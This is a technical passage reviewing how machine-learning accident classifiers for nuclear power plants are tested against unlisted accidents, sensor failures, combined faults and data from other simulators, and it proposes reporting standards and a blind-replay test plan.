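Even the good figures are optimistic, because the researchers tuned OpenMax on the withheld accident. OpenMax has a setting $\eta$, the number of most distant training examples used to fit its curve. In the May study, Kim and colleagues tried values from 10 to 300 and reported the one with the highest average accuracy, counting the withheld class in that average. The best value was 50 for steam line breaks, 30 for tube ruptures and 120 for LOCAs. A developer preparing for an unmodelled event cannot choose $\eta$ this way. The researchers recognise this and suggest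 choosing $\eta$ by leaving out a known class, but they did not test a value chosen that way on a different class.

A further problem is that the measured loss of accuracy on trained accidents probably includes windows on which the network trained, which would make false rejections look rarer than they are. Each run supplied 31 overlapping five-minute windows, and the researchers say they assigned 15% of the windows to the test set. But their result for LOCAs when steam line breaks were left out of training was 98.92%. No whole number of windows in a 15% test set gives that percentage, but 552 out of 558 does, and 558 is the total number of LOCA windows in the May study.

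More recent Korean work has extended the question to single components. In *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) used reconstruction errors to detect unfamiliar pump faults from vibration, and report better detection than with their baseline models. The result gives little information about accidents that affect the whole plant.

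### SCOPE's test on NPPAD

SCOPE's test is larger and closer to the full procedure. Aseeri trained it on LOCAs, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks. The 11 other NPPAD categories were unknowns. Five of them have between 82 and 101 runs, and the remaining six, including normal operation, have one run each and serve only as illustrations. (The study lists one of the six, "SP", as the seizure of a primary pump. According to Qi and colleagues, it is a spark for a hydrogen burn.)

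Aseeri assigned 50% of the known families' runs to training, 10% to validation, 20% to calibration and 20% to testing. No run appeared in more than one set, and he calculated the scaling of the sensor channels from the training runs alone. He chose the network configuration using only known accidents from the validation set. He repeated the main experiment with five random seeds, which determine the program's random choices, and reported means and standard deviations.

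SCOPE's AUROC was 0.884 ± 0.051. With the limit on false rejections set to 5%, it rejected 3.8 ± 0.8% of the known test runs, or five or six out of 143. It detected 80.9 ± 4.0% of the unknown runs, but the average conceals a sharp division:

| Withheld family | Runs | Detected as unknown | Median time to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letdown line break | 101 | about 100% | 290 s |
| Rod withdrawal | 100 | about 100% | 290 s |
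| Load rejection | 99 | about 100% | 302 s |
| Rod insertion | 82 | about 100% | 290 s |
| Moderator dilution | 100 | 8.8 ± 19.7% | Too few detections |

The overall AUROC of 0.884 obscures the same division because it averages over all unknown runs, weighting each family by its number of runs. A rejected run scores higher than every accepted one, and SCOPE accepted about 96% of the known runs. The four detected families, which account for 382 of the 482 unknown runs, must therefore have AUROCs between roughly 0.96 and 1. That means the AUROC for moderator dilution must be between about 0.44 and 0.59, which is close to chance.

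The results also depend on the threshold. When Aseeri lowered the limit on false rejections to 1%, without an added safety margin, detection fell to 63.3 ± 17.8%. The four easy families make up 79% of the unknown runs, so SCOPE must have missed some of their runs as well.

He then withheld each of the four known families in turn and retrained the network on the other three, using three seeds:

| Withheld family | Detected as unknown | False rejections among the other three | Overall AUROC |
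|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA | 99.8 ± 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.897 |
| Tube rupture | 100% | 4.3% | 0.920 |
| Feedwater line break | 100% | 4.6% | 0.870 |
| Steam line break | 36.0 ± 21.7% | 2.9% | 0.866 |

This is good evidence that the easy detections don't depend on one lucky choice of trained families. It also revealed a second failure, in which SCOPE would have labeled nearly two-thirds of the steam line breaks as known accidents.

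### Why SCOPE missed two families

Aseeri gives a physical reason for each failure. In a moderator dilution, unborated water gradually lowers the boron concentration, which slowly raises reactivity. Each of SCOPE's five-minute windows therefore contains only a small change. The network's summary of such a window stays close to its summaries of the accidents it was trained on, perhaps because the training data include small leaks whose early windows also look nearly steady.

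This may be true, but the spread across seeds suggests it is incomplete. A mean of 8.8% over five tests of 100 runs means 44 detections. The standard deviation is 19.7% only if all 44 came from one seed and the other four detected nothing. The physics of the dilution was the same every time, so the outcome must also depend on how the data were divided or on what the network happened to learn. One seed did worse than the others at diagnosing known accidents. Accuracy before rejection was at least 98% for four seeds, and the reported average of 95.2 ± 6.7% implies about 83% for the fifth. Results by seed would show whether the network that detected some dilutions was also the one that confused known accidents.

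Aseeri proposes combining short and long windows, adding radiation data, and checking the readings against balances of mass, energy and reactivity. Longer windows are the easiest remedy to try. In his search, windows of 60 samples (10 minutes) gave the most consistent accuracy on known accidents, but he selected a 30-sample configuration. A tester could repeat the dilution test with 60 samples, though any improvement would need to be confirmed on another slow accident.

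Steam line breaks were hard to detect when withheld from training because they share signatures with trained families, especially tube ruptures. Both accidents disturb a steam generator and lower primary pressure. But SCOPE detected every tube rupture when tube ruptures were withheld and steam line breaks were among the trained families. The resemblance probably caused problems only for steam line breaks because training without them doesn't require the network to keep the information that distinguishes them.

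The study by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Steam line breaks were also the hardest accident to detect there, and the ReLU network's 37.77% is close to SCOPE's 36%. Changing the activation function raised detection to 99.06% on the same sensor records. The breaks in that study were 500 to 1,000 cm², far larger than NPPAD's, so they may be easier to recognise. A tester can check the resemblance explanation directly by recording which label the classifier gives each missed run. If it labels most missed steam line breaks "LOCA", similarity to tube ruptures is the wrong explanation.

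### A score chosen on the withheld families

SCOPE's nearest-neighbour score had the highest AUROC of four scores that Aseeri compared on the same unknown families used for SCOPE's main results. The AUROCs were 0.806 for distance to the average of each known family, 0.775 for uncertainty between families, 0.884 for nearest-neighbour distance, and 0.830 for the maximum of the three. An earlier version of SCOPE used the maximum, which detected only about 13% of letdown line breaks, while the nearest-neighbour score detected about 100%.

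His explanation for the improvement is sensible. The first two scores have larger values, so they usually determined the maximum and hid the nearest-neighbour distance. But the results for letdown line breaks helped justify the score, so those runs are development data. The 100% is therefore a less reliable prediction for the next unfamiliar accident than it would have been if he had fixed the score beforehand.

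The improvement also weakens the physical explanation for moderator dilution, because if changing the score was enough to detect letdown line breaks, a supposedly hard family, another change might be enough to detect dilution. Aseeri now attributes the missed letdown line breaks to the old score, not to physics, and writes that only slow accidents like moderator dilution are fundamentally hard. However, the paper's conclusion still lists parts of the letdown line break family as hard for physical reasons.

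*GURU* (2026) compares four scoring rules on simulated disturbances in a small reactor cooled by heat pipes, using one encoder trained on normal operation. The results differed markedly with the rule, the reference data and the threshold. A nearest-neighbour rule gave the best balance there as well. This is modest independent support for Aseeri's choice, although the test was of detecting departures from normal operation.

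A developer can compare scores without using the five families reserved for the final test. The developer withholds the known families (LOCAs, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks) from training one at a time, chooses the score that works best across the four, and only then tests it on the other five. If those results lead to another change, the developer needs new families for the next test.

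SCOPE's number of neighbours, $k$, raises less concern. On three seeds, the AUROC was 0.868 with one neighbour, 0.859 with five and 0.826 with 50. Aseeri used five even though one scored higher, so he evidently did not pick $k$ to maximise this result.

Some numbers in the paper appear to date from the earlier version. It gives two values for the safety margin, 1.52 and 2.22, but only 1.52 matches the reported limits (5% divided by 1.52 is 3.3%), so 2.22 is probably outdated. The discussion also mentions detection within 7 to 12 minutes, whereas the results give about 290 seconds.

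The median detection time of 290 seconds is the length of the first window. SCOPE needs 30 samples, taken 10 seconds apart, so it has no complete window until 290 seconds after the first sample. The median therefore shows that at least half the detected runs crossed the threshold at the first opportunity, but not how quickly a method with shorter windows could have detected them. If Qi and colleagues are right that the fault starts at 20 seconds, SCOPE's first possible answer comes 270 seconds after the fault. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the injection about that long into the accident.

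### Why another study got 0.9989 on the same data

Aseeri compared SCOPE's score with seven others, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.758 for OpenMax to 0.820 ± 0.064 for the Mahalanobis distance. Ohemeng and Sheldon's chi-squared detector, also a Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.9989 on the same dataset, but it only had to separate accidents from normal operation, not unlisted accidents from listed ones.

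The table compares the two sets of results. The chi-squared column gives the share of samples that differed enough from normal operation to raise an alarm. The SCOPE column gives the share of runs that SCOPE rejected as unlisted.

| Accident | Chi-squared detector | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator dilution | 100% | 8.8% |
| Letdown line break | 100% | about 100% |
| Rod withdrawal | 100% | about 100% |
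| Rod insertion | 92.5% | about 100% |
| Load rejection | 70.6% | about 100% |

Moderator dilution was easy to distinguish from normal operation, but SCOPE almost never distinguished it from the accidents used in training. Load rejection was the hardest accident for the chi-squared detector but an easy one for SCOPE. An accident's alarm rate therefore cannot replace a test that withholds its family from training.

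The gap between 0.820 and 0.9989 has other causes too. Ohemeng and Sheldon scored individual samples of 96 raw channels, whereas Aseeri scored whole runs after a network had reduced each window to 32 numbers. A tester could isolate the effect of the question by applying the same score to the same runs twice, first against normal operation and then against the listed accidents. NPPAD has only one normal run, so this would require more simulations of normal operation.

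### Near and far unknowns

An untrained event can be a near unknown or a far unknown, which resembles no trained accident, depending on which accidents the classifier trained on. A steam line break may be a near unknown for a classifier trained only on LOCAs and tube ruptures. Rod withdrawal was probably a far unknown for SCOPE, whose trained families are all breaks or ruptures, but it could be a near unknown for a classifier trained on moderator dilutions.

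Testers should therefore avoid withholding only the accidents that look most unusual. Before training, they can rank the families by the distance from each withheld run to its closest training run, using rescaled sensor readings. A reactor engineer can provide a second ranking by judging which accidents move the main pressures, temperatures and levels in the same direction. It would be circular to call an accident "near" because the classifier failed to reject it, and then explain the failure by its nearness.

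Predictions about which accidents will be hard to detect can be wrong. SCOPE detected nearly all the letdown line breaks and load rejections, although Aseeri describes these, along with moderator dilutions, as mild accidents whose gradual changes may overlap with those of known accidents.

Nearness also varies within a family. A load rejection of 1% barely disturbs the plant, and a 1 cm² pipe break has little effect in its first few minutes. If NPPAD's runs cover the whole severity scale, SCOPE rejected even the mildest load rejections, usually in the first window, while accepting nearly all small LOCAs. This is surprising enough to justify checking whether the files have different starting values, which might separate the two accidents regardless of their physical effects. Detection rates by severity would help test this, since a detector that relies on an accident's effects should do worst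 on the mildest cases.

A low score is weak reassurance. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* notes that a forecast can be badly wrong while staying close to the training data, and that averaging the distance over time can understate a brief departure from it. SCOPE avoids this averaging by using each run's highest score, but it can still miss an event if every window resembles an accident in the training data.

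### What to report

Readers need four results to judge a classifier that can reject runs, and each can mislead without the others. Accuracy on accepted runs is the easiest to misread because it covers only the known accidents that the classifier did not reject. SCOPE scored 100% on this measure in four of its five seeds, but it would also give operators names for any unknown accidents it failed to reject.

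Suppose 10% of real events are unknown, and SCOPE rejects 3.8% of the known ones and labels the rest correctly. If it detects 80.9% of the unknown events, its average on the five withheld families, about 98% of its labels are correct. If the unknown events resemble moderator dilution and it detects only 8.8% of them, about 90% of its labels are correct, hardly better than without rejection. Test results should therefore list missed unknown events separately for each family, and because there are few families, confidence intervals have to account for the variation between them.

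| Result | What to state | SCOPE's result at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | Share of known test runs answered "unknown", for each trained family, and the limit set before the test | 3.8% over all four families together |
| Missed unknowns by family | Share of each withheld family's runs that received a known accident name, and which names they received | Moderator dilution 91.2%; steam line break 64.0% when withheld; about 0% for the seven others |
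| Accuracy on accepted runs | Correct names divided by known runs accepted, for each seed | 100% for four of five seeds |
| Time to rejection | Median and 90th percentile after the fault starts, the earliest possible time, and the share never rejected | Median about 290 s from the start of the file, which is also the earliest possible time |

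## Testing with combined faults, other simulators and recorded events

A withheld accident family still comes from the simulator that produced the training data, usually at the same starting power and with every sensor working. A tester can remove these similarities in steps by changing the conditions within that simulator, then switching to another simulator, and finally using measurements from test facilities and real plants, though these supply very few runs.

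### Larger breaks and different starting powers

To test a classifier on accidents more severe than those it has seen, the developer trains it on small breaks and the tester gives it large ones. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* includes LOCAs of 20 sizes between 2.5% and 50%. Training on the ten smallest and testing on the ten largest would need no new simulations. If the sizes are evenly spaced, the largest test break would be twice the size of the largest training break.

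Classifying a break larger than any in the training data is harder than classifying one between two trained sizes, because a larger break also changes the timing. Water leaves at a rate roughly proportional to the area of the break, so doubling the area roughly halves the time the pressure takes to fall. In the IAEA's complete pipe break, the pressure falls to the level at which the accumulators start injecting water in about 10 seconds. NPPAD samples are also 10 seconds apart, so a network trained on gradual falls would receive this one as a single jump.

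The right answer is still "LOCA", because the operators need the same procedure. "Unknown" is a false rejection, which deprives the operators of some help but doesn't mislead them. "Steam line break" is worse because it does mislead them. The tester should report the answers by break size. A classifier trained on breaks of up to 100 cm² that fails at 110 cm² has probably learned particular rates of change instead of the pattern. If it fails only above 1,000 cm², adding a few large breaks to the training data may be enough.

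To test the effect of starting power, the tester simulates the listed accidents again at, say, 75% and 50% power. The classifier should give each accident the same name as at full power. If it outputs "unknown" instead, the tester can find out why by also scoring a steady record at the new power with no accident. If that record's score also exceeds the rejection threshold, the classifier is rejecting the power level, regardless of the accident.

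*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) shows how this can happen in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare diagnosis methods. Examples of one fault recorded in two operating modes formed two clusters in the network's internal features. A single average for that fault would lie between the clusters, far from both. A threshold wide enough to include both clusters would also accept unfamiliar faults that fall between them.

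Li and colleagues' remedy is to divide each fault class into clusters and measure how far a sample is from the nearest cluster's centre. A developer could do the same with accidents simulated at 50% and 100% power. However, Li and colleagues define their test data as coming from the same operating modes as the training data, so their results can't show how the method would handle a power level between the two. A tester would have to add runs at 75% power to check this.

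*A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* instead uses a separate class for each fault at each of three power levels. A fault at 60% power, which is not one of those levels, then has no correct class, even if the classifier was trained on that fault at all three. A tester should therefore count any of the fault's three labels as correct when measuring such a classifier's accuracy.

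### Two failures at once

Three of the same study's 21 classes are compound faults, such as a cold-leg break together with a steam line break. The best of its four networks reached 95.4% accuracy, against 91.5% to 92.6% for the others. This compound-fault test is less demanding than it looks, because all four networks had trained on those combinations. The result shows that a network can learn to recognise a combination it has been given, but not what it would do with a new one.

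The test images probably also came from the same runs as the training images. The researchers turned the 10,725 plant parameters at each moment into one greyscale image, with 1,200 moments per fault. One run for each of the 21 classes would contain about 270 million values, which fits the "over 200 million" in the paper. With only one run per class, any split would put images from the same run in both the training and test sets.

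A developer cannot give every combination of faults its own class. *A Hybrid Feature Selection and Multi-Label Driven Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method*, a paper on gearboxes, points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of faults. NPPAD's twelve graded accident types have 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, including the case with no fault but not counting differences in severity or timing.

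Multi-label classification avoids this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each fault. In a common version, the network converts each raw score $z_i$ into its own probability:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Suppose the scores are 4 for a LOCA, 3 for a loss of feedwater and −5 for a steam line break. The probabilities are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.01, so the program reports the first two. Softmax would give the LOCA 73% and the loss of feedwater 27%, and an ordinary classifier would name only the LOCA. The multi-label version can also answer "none of these". The unlisted event in the earlier softmax example, with scores of −3, −5 and −6, would get no probability above 0.05. (As before, nothing in training guarantees that an unlisted event has low scores.)

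A classifier can recognize a combination of faults that was absent from its training data. *Compound Fault Diagnosis of Planetary Gearbox Based on Improved LTSS-BoW Model* trained a network on normal operation and two gear faults occurring separately, then tested it on both faults together. In ten repetitions, both faults scored well above the decision threshold and normal operation scored far below it.

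It may not work as well in a reactor, because two failures in a plant act on the same pressures and temperatures, whereas two damaged gears can each leave a recognisable trace in the vibration signal. A LOCA lowers the primary pressure, while a loss of feedwater heats the primary water and tends to raise it. Together they may produce a pressure curve unlike that of either fault alone. The faults can also hide each other. *Broad zero-shot diagnosis for rotating machinery with untrained compound faults* (2024) adds a step that screens out untrained compounds before classification, because the classifier otherwise tends to label them as a single fault from its training.

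Ideally, a classifier names every fault in a compound accident, but it often can't if the combination was missing from its training data. It may then name only some of the faults or reject the event. The table ranks some possible answers to a LOCA with a loss of feedwater.

| Answer | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "LOCA and loss of feedwater" | Correct |
| "LOCA, with other changes unexplained" | Partly correct; the operators know that they should look further |
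| "Unknown" | Less useful, but not misleading |
| "LOCA" | Incomplete; acceptable only if the LOCA procedure is safe without feedwater |
| "Steam line break" | Wrong |

The fourth row needs an engineer's judgement. In a LOCA with one failed injection pump, operators given the answer "LOCA" would follow a procedure that has them check the pumps anyway. In a tube rupture with a valve stuck open on the damaged steam generator, the answer "tube rupture" alone is more dangerous, because the operators would try to isolate that steam generator and the open valve would prevent it. The tester should settle these cases with someone who knows the procedures before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to count every partly correct answer as a success.

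The classifier must also be able to give partial names. *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power first-second circuit* (2024) arranges its labels in three levels, from broad to specific. For faults in the primary loop, its network was 97.22% accurate at the broadest level and 96.23% at the most specific, while a competing method's accuracy fell from 95.35% to 80.41%. With labels like these, a program could answer "primary loop fault, type unknown" when only the broad label is reliable. But these figures come from the validation set and cover only listed faults, so the tester would still have to check whether an unlisted leak gets the right broad label.

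Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, treat rejection as the correct answer. In one set of tests on bearings, they trained on normal bearings and two single faults, then changed the speed or load and added a combined fault as the unknown. They score the result with

$$H=\frac{2\,A_{\text{known}}\,A_{\text{unknown}}}{A_{\text{known}}+A_{\text{unknown}}}$$

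where $A_{\text{known}}$ is the accuracy on known faults and $A_{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown ones rejected. A classifier with 98% and 10% has an $H$ of 18%, whereas the plain average is 54%. This makes it hard to hide a failure to reject.

Changing the conditions and the faults together is realistic, but the size of the change matters. In the first task on another bearing dataset, Zhu and colleagues reached an $H$ of 94.8%, but the speed changed only from 1,797 to 1,772 revolutions per minute, or 1.4%. One of their harder tasks raises the speed from 900 to 1,500. A nuclear tester should report how much the starting power changed and also test each change separately. If the classifier mislabels a compound accident at half power, the tester needs to know whether the change in power alone would have caused the error.

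### Operator actions after the fault

Testing the effect of a delayed operator action requires two runs. Both start with the same accident, but in one the operators cut the injection or stop the coolant pumps after five minutes. The two records are identical until then, so any later difference in the classifier's answer comes from the action. The right answer normally stays the same, because the action doesn't repair the original fault.

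If the network's output changes from "LOCA" to another accident when the injection stops, the network has probably learned the automatic response as part of the accident's signature. If the output changes to "unknown", the operators lose the diagnosis just after intervening, when they may most need to know whether they have made a mistake. The tester should vary the delay before the intervention, because the pressure is still changing quickly after two minutes but may have settled after 20.

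Real events can combine operator actions with new failures. At the Ginna plant in New York in 1982, a steam generator tube ruptured, the operators opened a relief valve on the pressuriser to lower the primary pressure, and the valve stuck open. The label "tube rupture" would still have been correct but incomplete, because it left out the stuck valve. Choi and Lee acknowledge that their tests included no operator actions.

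### Failed and drifting sensors

Those tests do give some of the clearest numbers on failed sensors. Choi and Lee simulated 1,850 runs of nine accidents, including a stuck-open relief valve, and used 453 of them for testing. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if the right accident had the largest softmax output from 200 seconds until the run ended at 900 seconds. With every sensor working, all 453 diagnoses were correct.

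They then corrupted one of seven channels at a time, starting one second into the run. The channel either drifted upwards or downwards at two or ten times the normal rate of change, or stuck at zero. Applying these five errors to each of the seven channels in 453 runs gave 15,855 tests, and accuracy fell to 82.71%.

| Faulty channel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reactor vessel water level | 93.47% |
| Flow from the steam generator to the coolant pump | 93.20% |
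| Pressuriser pressure | 92.98% |
| Water level in one steam generator | 87.55% |
| Cold-leg temperature | 83.05% |
| Containment pressure | 68.65% |
| Radiation in the secondary loop | 60.04% |

Choi and Lee attribute the result in the last row to the importance of secondary radiation for distinguishing a tube rupture from a LOCA. This can explain only part of the failures. An accuracy of 60.04% means about 905 failures in 2,265 tests, but only 180 of those tests were tube ruptures. Even if the classifier got all 180 wrong, it also failed in about 725 of the other 2,085 tests, more than a third. A false radiation reading may have made other accidents look like tube ruptures. A table of the wrong labels would show whether this happened, and any sensor test should include one.

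With one bad sensor, the classifier should usually still name the accident, if the remaining channels are enough to identify it. If the bad channel is the only one that separates two accidents, the classifier should give both names or reject the input. A confident wrong name means the classifier relies on one instrument without checking it against the others.

Choi and Lee also tried two repairs. A network that gradually reduces the influence of a missing channel brought accuracy back to 96.75%. Missforest, which uses many decision trees to estimate the missing channel from the rest, brought it back to 100% but took about nine seconds on average. Both repairs depend on another program to identify the failed sensor. There were 3,171 repair tests, exactly one for each run and channel, so Choi and Lee appear to have removed the channel without distinguishing the five errors. If so, the 100%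 doesn't account for mistakes in identifying the failed sensor.

Repairing sensor readings can also hide unmodelled events, because Missforest learned the relations between channels from the listed accidents. Suppose an accident that is not on the list makes the pressuriser level rise while the pressure falls, as at Three Mile Island. The fault detector may flag the level sensor as failed, and the repair may replace its reading with a falling level. The classifier then gets a record that looks like an ordinary LOCA, with no sign of anything unusual. A tester should therefore also pass the withheld accident families through the sensor repair and compare the rejection rates with and without it.

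Stefenon and Yow describe their more recent network as robust to sensor drift, with an average accuracy above 96%. They tested only whether it could distinguish unaltered normal records from normal records in which they had replaced one reading with its value during an accident. They write that the method doesn't aim to model gradual drift. The test also doesn't show how well the network classifies accidents while a sensor is drifting.

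The datasets were also very small. The network's accuracy was 96.67% with 10 samples, 95.56% with 15, 93.33% with 20 and 97.78% with 30. Two standard methods with default settings also reached 97.78% with 30 samples, so the task may be easy. Real drift begins with errors too small to notice, the range in which the chi-squared detector on NPPAD did worst. A useful drift test therefore starts from zero error, increases it slowly during an accident and records the error at which the classifier's label changes.

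### Another simulator or another plant

So far, every test record has come from the simulator that supplied the training data. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) uses one code, GOTHIC, both to generate training data and to stand in for the plant, a sodium-cooled experimental reactor. The researchers chose this setup so that any error would come from their networks and not from a mismatch between codes. This is a sound way to debug a network, but it removes the mismatch between simulated and real data that a simulator-trained classifier will encounter in a plant.

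*Event diagnosis method for a nuclear power plant using meta-learning* (2024) trained a classifier on data from a simulator of a 990 MWe Westinghouse reactor and tested it in simulators of the APR1400, a 1,400 MWe Korean design. The classifier diagnosed all 117 scenarios correctly. The method is based on the idea that readings follow the same trends in the same accident, even if two plants have different pressures and temperatures.

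The classifier is a prototypical network. A network $f$ turns each record into a list of numbers, and the prototype $c_k$ of an accident class is the average of those lists over $n_k$ examples:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}f(x_i),\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{e^{-d(f(x),c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(f(x),c_j)}}$$

The distance $d$ is small when a new record resembles the prototype, and the program picks the class with the highest $p_k$. Used this way, it is still a closed-set classifier. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves each $p_k$ unchanged, as with ordinary softmax, so the program can assign a high probability to one class even when an event is far from all prototypes. A developer could reject records whose smallest distance is too large, but that threshold would also have to work in the second plant.

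Getting 117 out of 117 right is good evidence that a classifier can transfer between two simulated plants. If the scenarios were an independent sample of the accidents that matter, the true error rate would be below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. But the researchers presumably chose the scenarios, so this bound may not apply. The reported result also covers only naming events on the classifier's list, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail to recognize an event as unknown.

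The assumption of identical trends should also be tested separately. *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* uses the same kind of network and treats a second simulator as the actual plant. It justifies the assumption by saying that symptoms are almost identical in the simulator and the real plant. This is plausible for a plain pipe break, but it was false for the pressuriser level in the 1979 training simulator, where the trend went in the wrong direction.

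Knowledge distillation is another proposed way to make a classifier less dependent on its simulator. The developer trains a large network, then trains a smaller one to reproduce its softmax outputs instead of the bare labels. For instance, if the large network assigns 10% to LOCA for a certain tube rupture, the smaller one learns to do the same. This may smooth out some quirks of the training data, but everything the smaller network learns still comes from the same simulations, so it needs the same test on a second simulator as any other classifier.

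Changing the simulator and the plant together makes a failure hard to explain. A tester can separate the two effects by changing only the simulator in one test and only the plant in another. If the classifier fails only when the simulator changes, it has learned details of the original simulator's equations or numerical methods. If it fails only when the plant changes, it has learned values specific to the original plant, which matters less if nobody intends to use the classifier at other plants.

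Before either test, the tester has to match the channels by name, unit and location, and decide how to rescale them. One option is to express each reading as a change from that plant's steady value. If the developer adjusts this mapping until the classifier identifies the second simulator's accidents correctly, those accidents have become development data.

Passing on a second simulator is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two codes can agree and both be wrong. Let $y$ be the true pressure at some moment, $b$ an error that the codes share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their separate errors. The two results are $y+b+e_1$ and $y+b+e_2$, so

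$$y_1-y_2=e_1-e_2$$

Comparing two codes cannot reveal an error they share, however large it is. Shared errors are likely, since many codes use the same published formulas for heat transfer and for steam and water escaping through a break, and modellers fitted those formulas to some of the same experiments. Two codes that both keep all the steam in the pressuriser would both show the level falling in an accident where it really rises. Before counting a second code as independent, the tester should list the main equations and fitted formulas of both codes and mark those they share.

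### Test facilities and plant records

Only measurements can reveal an error that all the codes share. To measure how accidents develop, engineers have built scaled-down copies of reactor cooling systems, called integral test facilities. LOFT in Idaho had a 50 MW nuclear reactor and ran pipe-break and loss-of-feedwater experiments until the mid-1980s. PKL in Germany and ATLAS in South Korea use electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Records of past incidents at real plants also provide measurements.

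None of the studies discussed so far tested an accident classifier on a facility experiment or a recorded accident. These studies are only part of the literature, so such a test may exist, but a developer who claims to have one should be able to name the experiments or events. The closest study is *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants*, which uses records from a working plant, but its network detects abnormalities and doesn't classify accidents.

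Developers have practical reasons to keep using simulations. *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022) describes experimental data as scarce, expensive and hard to obtain. *Post-hoc Interpretability based Parameter Selection for Data Oriented Nuclear Reactor Accident Diagnosis* (2022) describes transient records from real reactors as few and uneven. A tester who has the data still faces four problems.

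**Scaling.** A facility may run faster than a plant. ATLAS has half the height of the plant it represents, and under the usual scaling rules time shrinks with the square root of height:

$$\frac{t_{\text{facility}}}{t_{\text{plant}}}=\sqrt{\frac{h_{\text{facility}}}{h_{\text{plant}}}}=\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$$

A change that takes 100 seconds in the plant takes about 71 in the facility. For a classifier that expects a sample every 10 seconds, the tester would take one every 7.1 seconds and relabel the samples as 10 seconds apart. Other differences cannot be corrected this way. PKL is limited to roughly 45 bar, so it cannot reproduce the early fall from 155 bar, and electric heaters respond to a control program, not to boron or control rods.

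One way to avoid this problem is to test the method instead of the finished classifier. The developer simulates the facility with its real height and pressure, trains a copy of the classifier on those simulations and tests the copy on the facility's measurements. Success would show that a classifier trained this way can recognise physical accidents, but it would not validate the weights that the plant will use. The tester should also avoid experiments that the simulation code's developers used to adjust it, because the simulation will match those unusually well.

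A record from the 1980s will not contain all 96 of NPPAD's channels. Before using it, the tester should delete the missing channels from simulated runs and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy drops from 99% to 70% in the simulations, a wrong answer on the real record is weak evidence of a problem with the simulated physics. Even one instrument can matter a lot, as Choi and Lee's radiation channel shows. The remaining channels also need to be aligned in time. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series* explains that a distant temperature sensor may respond minutes or even hours after one near the core, and that timestamps had to be aligned, gaps filled and errors corrected first. Whoever prepares the record should not know the classifier's answer, since small choices about filling gaps could change it.

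**Few events.** If the classifier gets all of $n$ independent events right, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 26% for 10 events and just under 5% for 60. There will probably never be enough serious events to set a tight limit. Tube ruptures are among the better candidates because they have occurred at several plants, including Ginna and Japan's Mihama 2, but ten tube ruptures would test a classifier on only one family of accidents.

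Labels for real events are less certain than those for simulated runs, whose causes are set in advance. The cause of a real event comes from an investigation report, which may be incomplete or disputed, and the correct label can change as the event develops. At Ginna, it was "tube rupture" until the relief valve stuck and "tube rupture with an open relief valve" afterwards. Two engineers should label each event independently, noting when each label applies, before anyone runs the classifier. Where they disagree, the tester can accept both answers and report how the score changes if either is excluded.

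### A blind replay

In a blind replay, a team independent of the developer feeds recorded events to the classifier as if they were happening now, and nobody can adjust the classifier after learning what the events are. The procedure has six steps.

1. The developer hands over the complete program, including the network's weights, the scaling limits, the rejection threshold and the rules for missing channels. The team stores a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later change is detectable.
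2. The team chooses the events by a written rule, such as every event in a given database within certain years that has a usable record. It doesn't tell the developer which ones qualified.
3. Two engineers write down the acceptable answers for each period of each event.
4. The team removes plant names and dates, converts the channels, and mixes the accidents with ordinary shutdowns.
5. It feeds in the samples one at a time, so that the program cannot use later readings, and logs the time, label, class shares and rejection score after each one.
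6. It compares the log with the acceptable answers at times fixed in advance, for example 2, 5, 10 and 30 minutes after the fault, and publishes every event, including the failures.

The ordinary shutdowns reveal whether a program does well on unlisted accidents only because it always answers "unknown". The log is needed because a classifier's answer can change during an event. If it answers "steam line break" for eight minutes and then correctly answers "LOCA", the operators may already have acted on the first answer.

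Some classifiers continue to learn while in use, which complicates the freeze. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for gearboxes and motors that is meant to adapt to new speeds and loads. A fixed copy of the network labels incoming samples, and a second copy trains on those labels when they are confident and consistent with recent ones. If an accident is unlisted, the fixed copy could confidently and consistently give it the same wrong name, and the second copy would then train on that name. Liu and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in methods of this kind. In a replay, the team should freeze the updating rule and restore the original weights before each event, so that the score doesn't depend on the order of the events.

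Three Mile Island is a poor choice for a blind replay because every developer knows it and many have designed classifiers with it in mind. It can still serve as an open demonstration. Less famous incidents, such as Davis-Besse in 1977, are better candidates if usable records of them survive.

### A worked test plan

The plan below is for a classifier trained on NPPAD's twelve graded accident types. It assumes that the rejection threshold is set and the withheld-family tests are complete. The numbers are a reasonable starting point for a small team, not a standard.

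| Test | How the number arises | Runs | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger breaks | 6 sizes from 150 to 2,800 cm², in the hot and cold legs | 12 | "LOCA" |
| Starting power | 12 accident types × 3 severities at 75% and 50% power (72); 6 types × 3 severities at hot zero power (18) | 90 | Same name as at full power |
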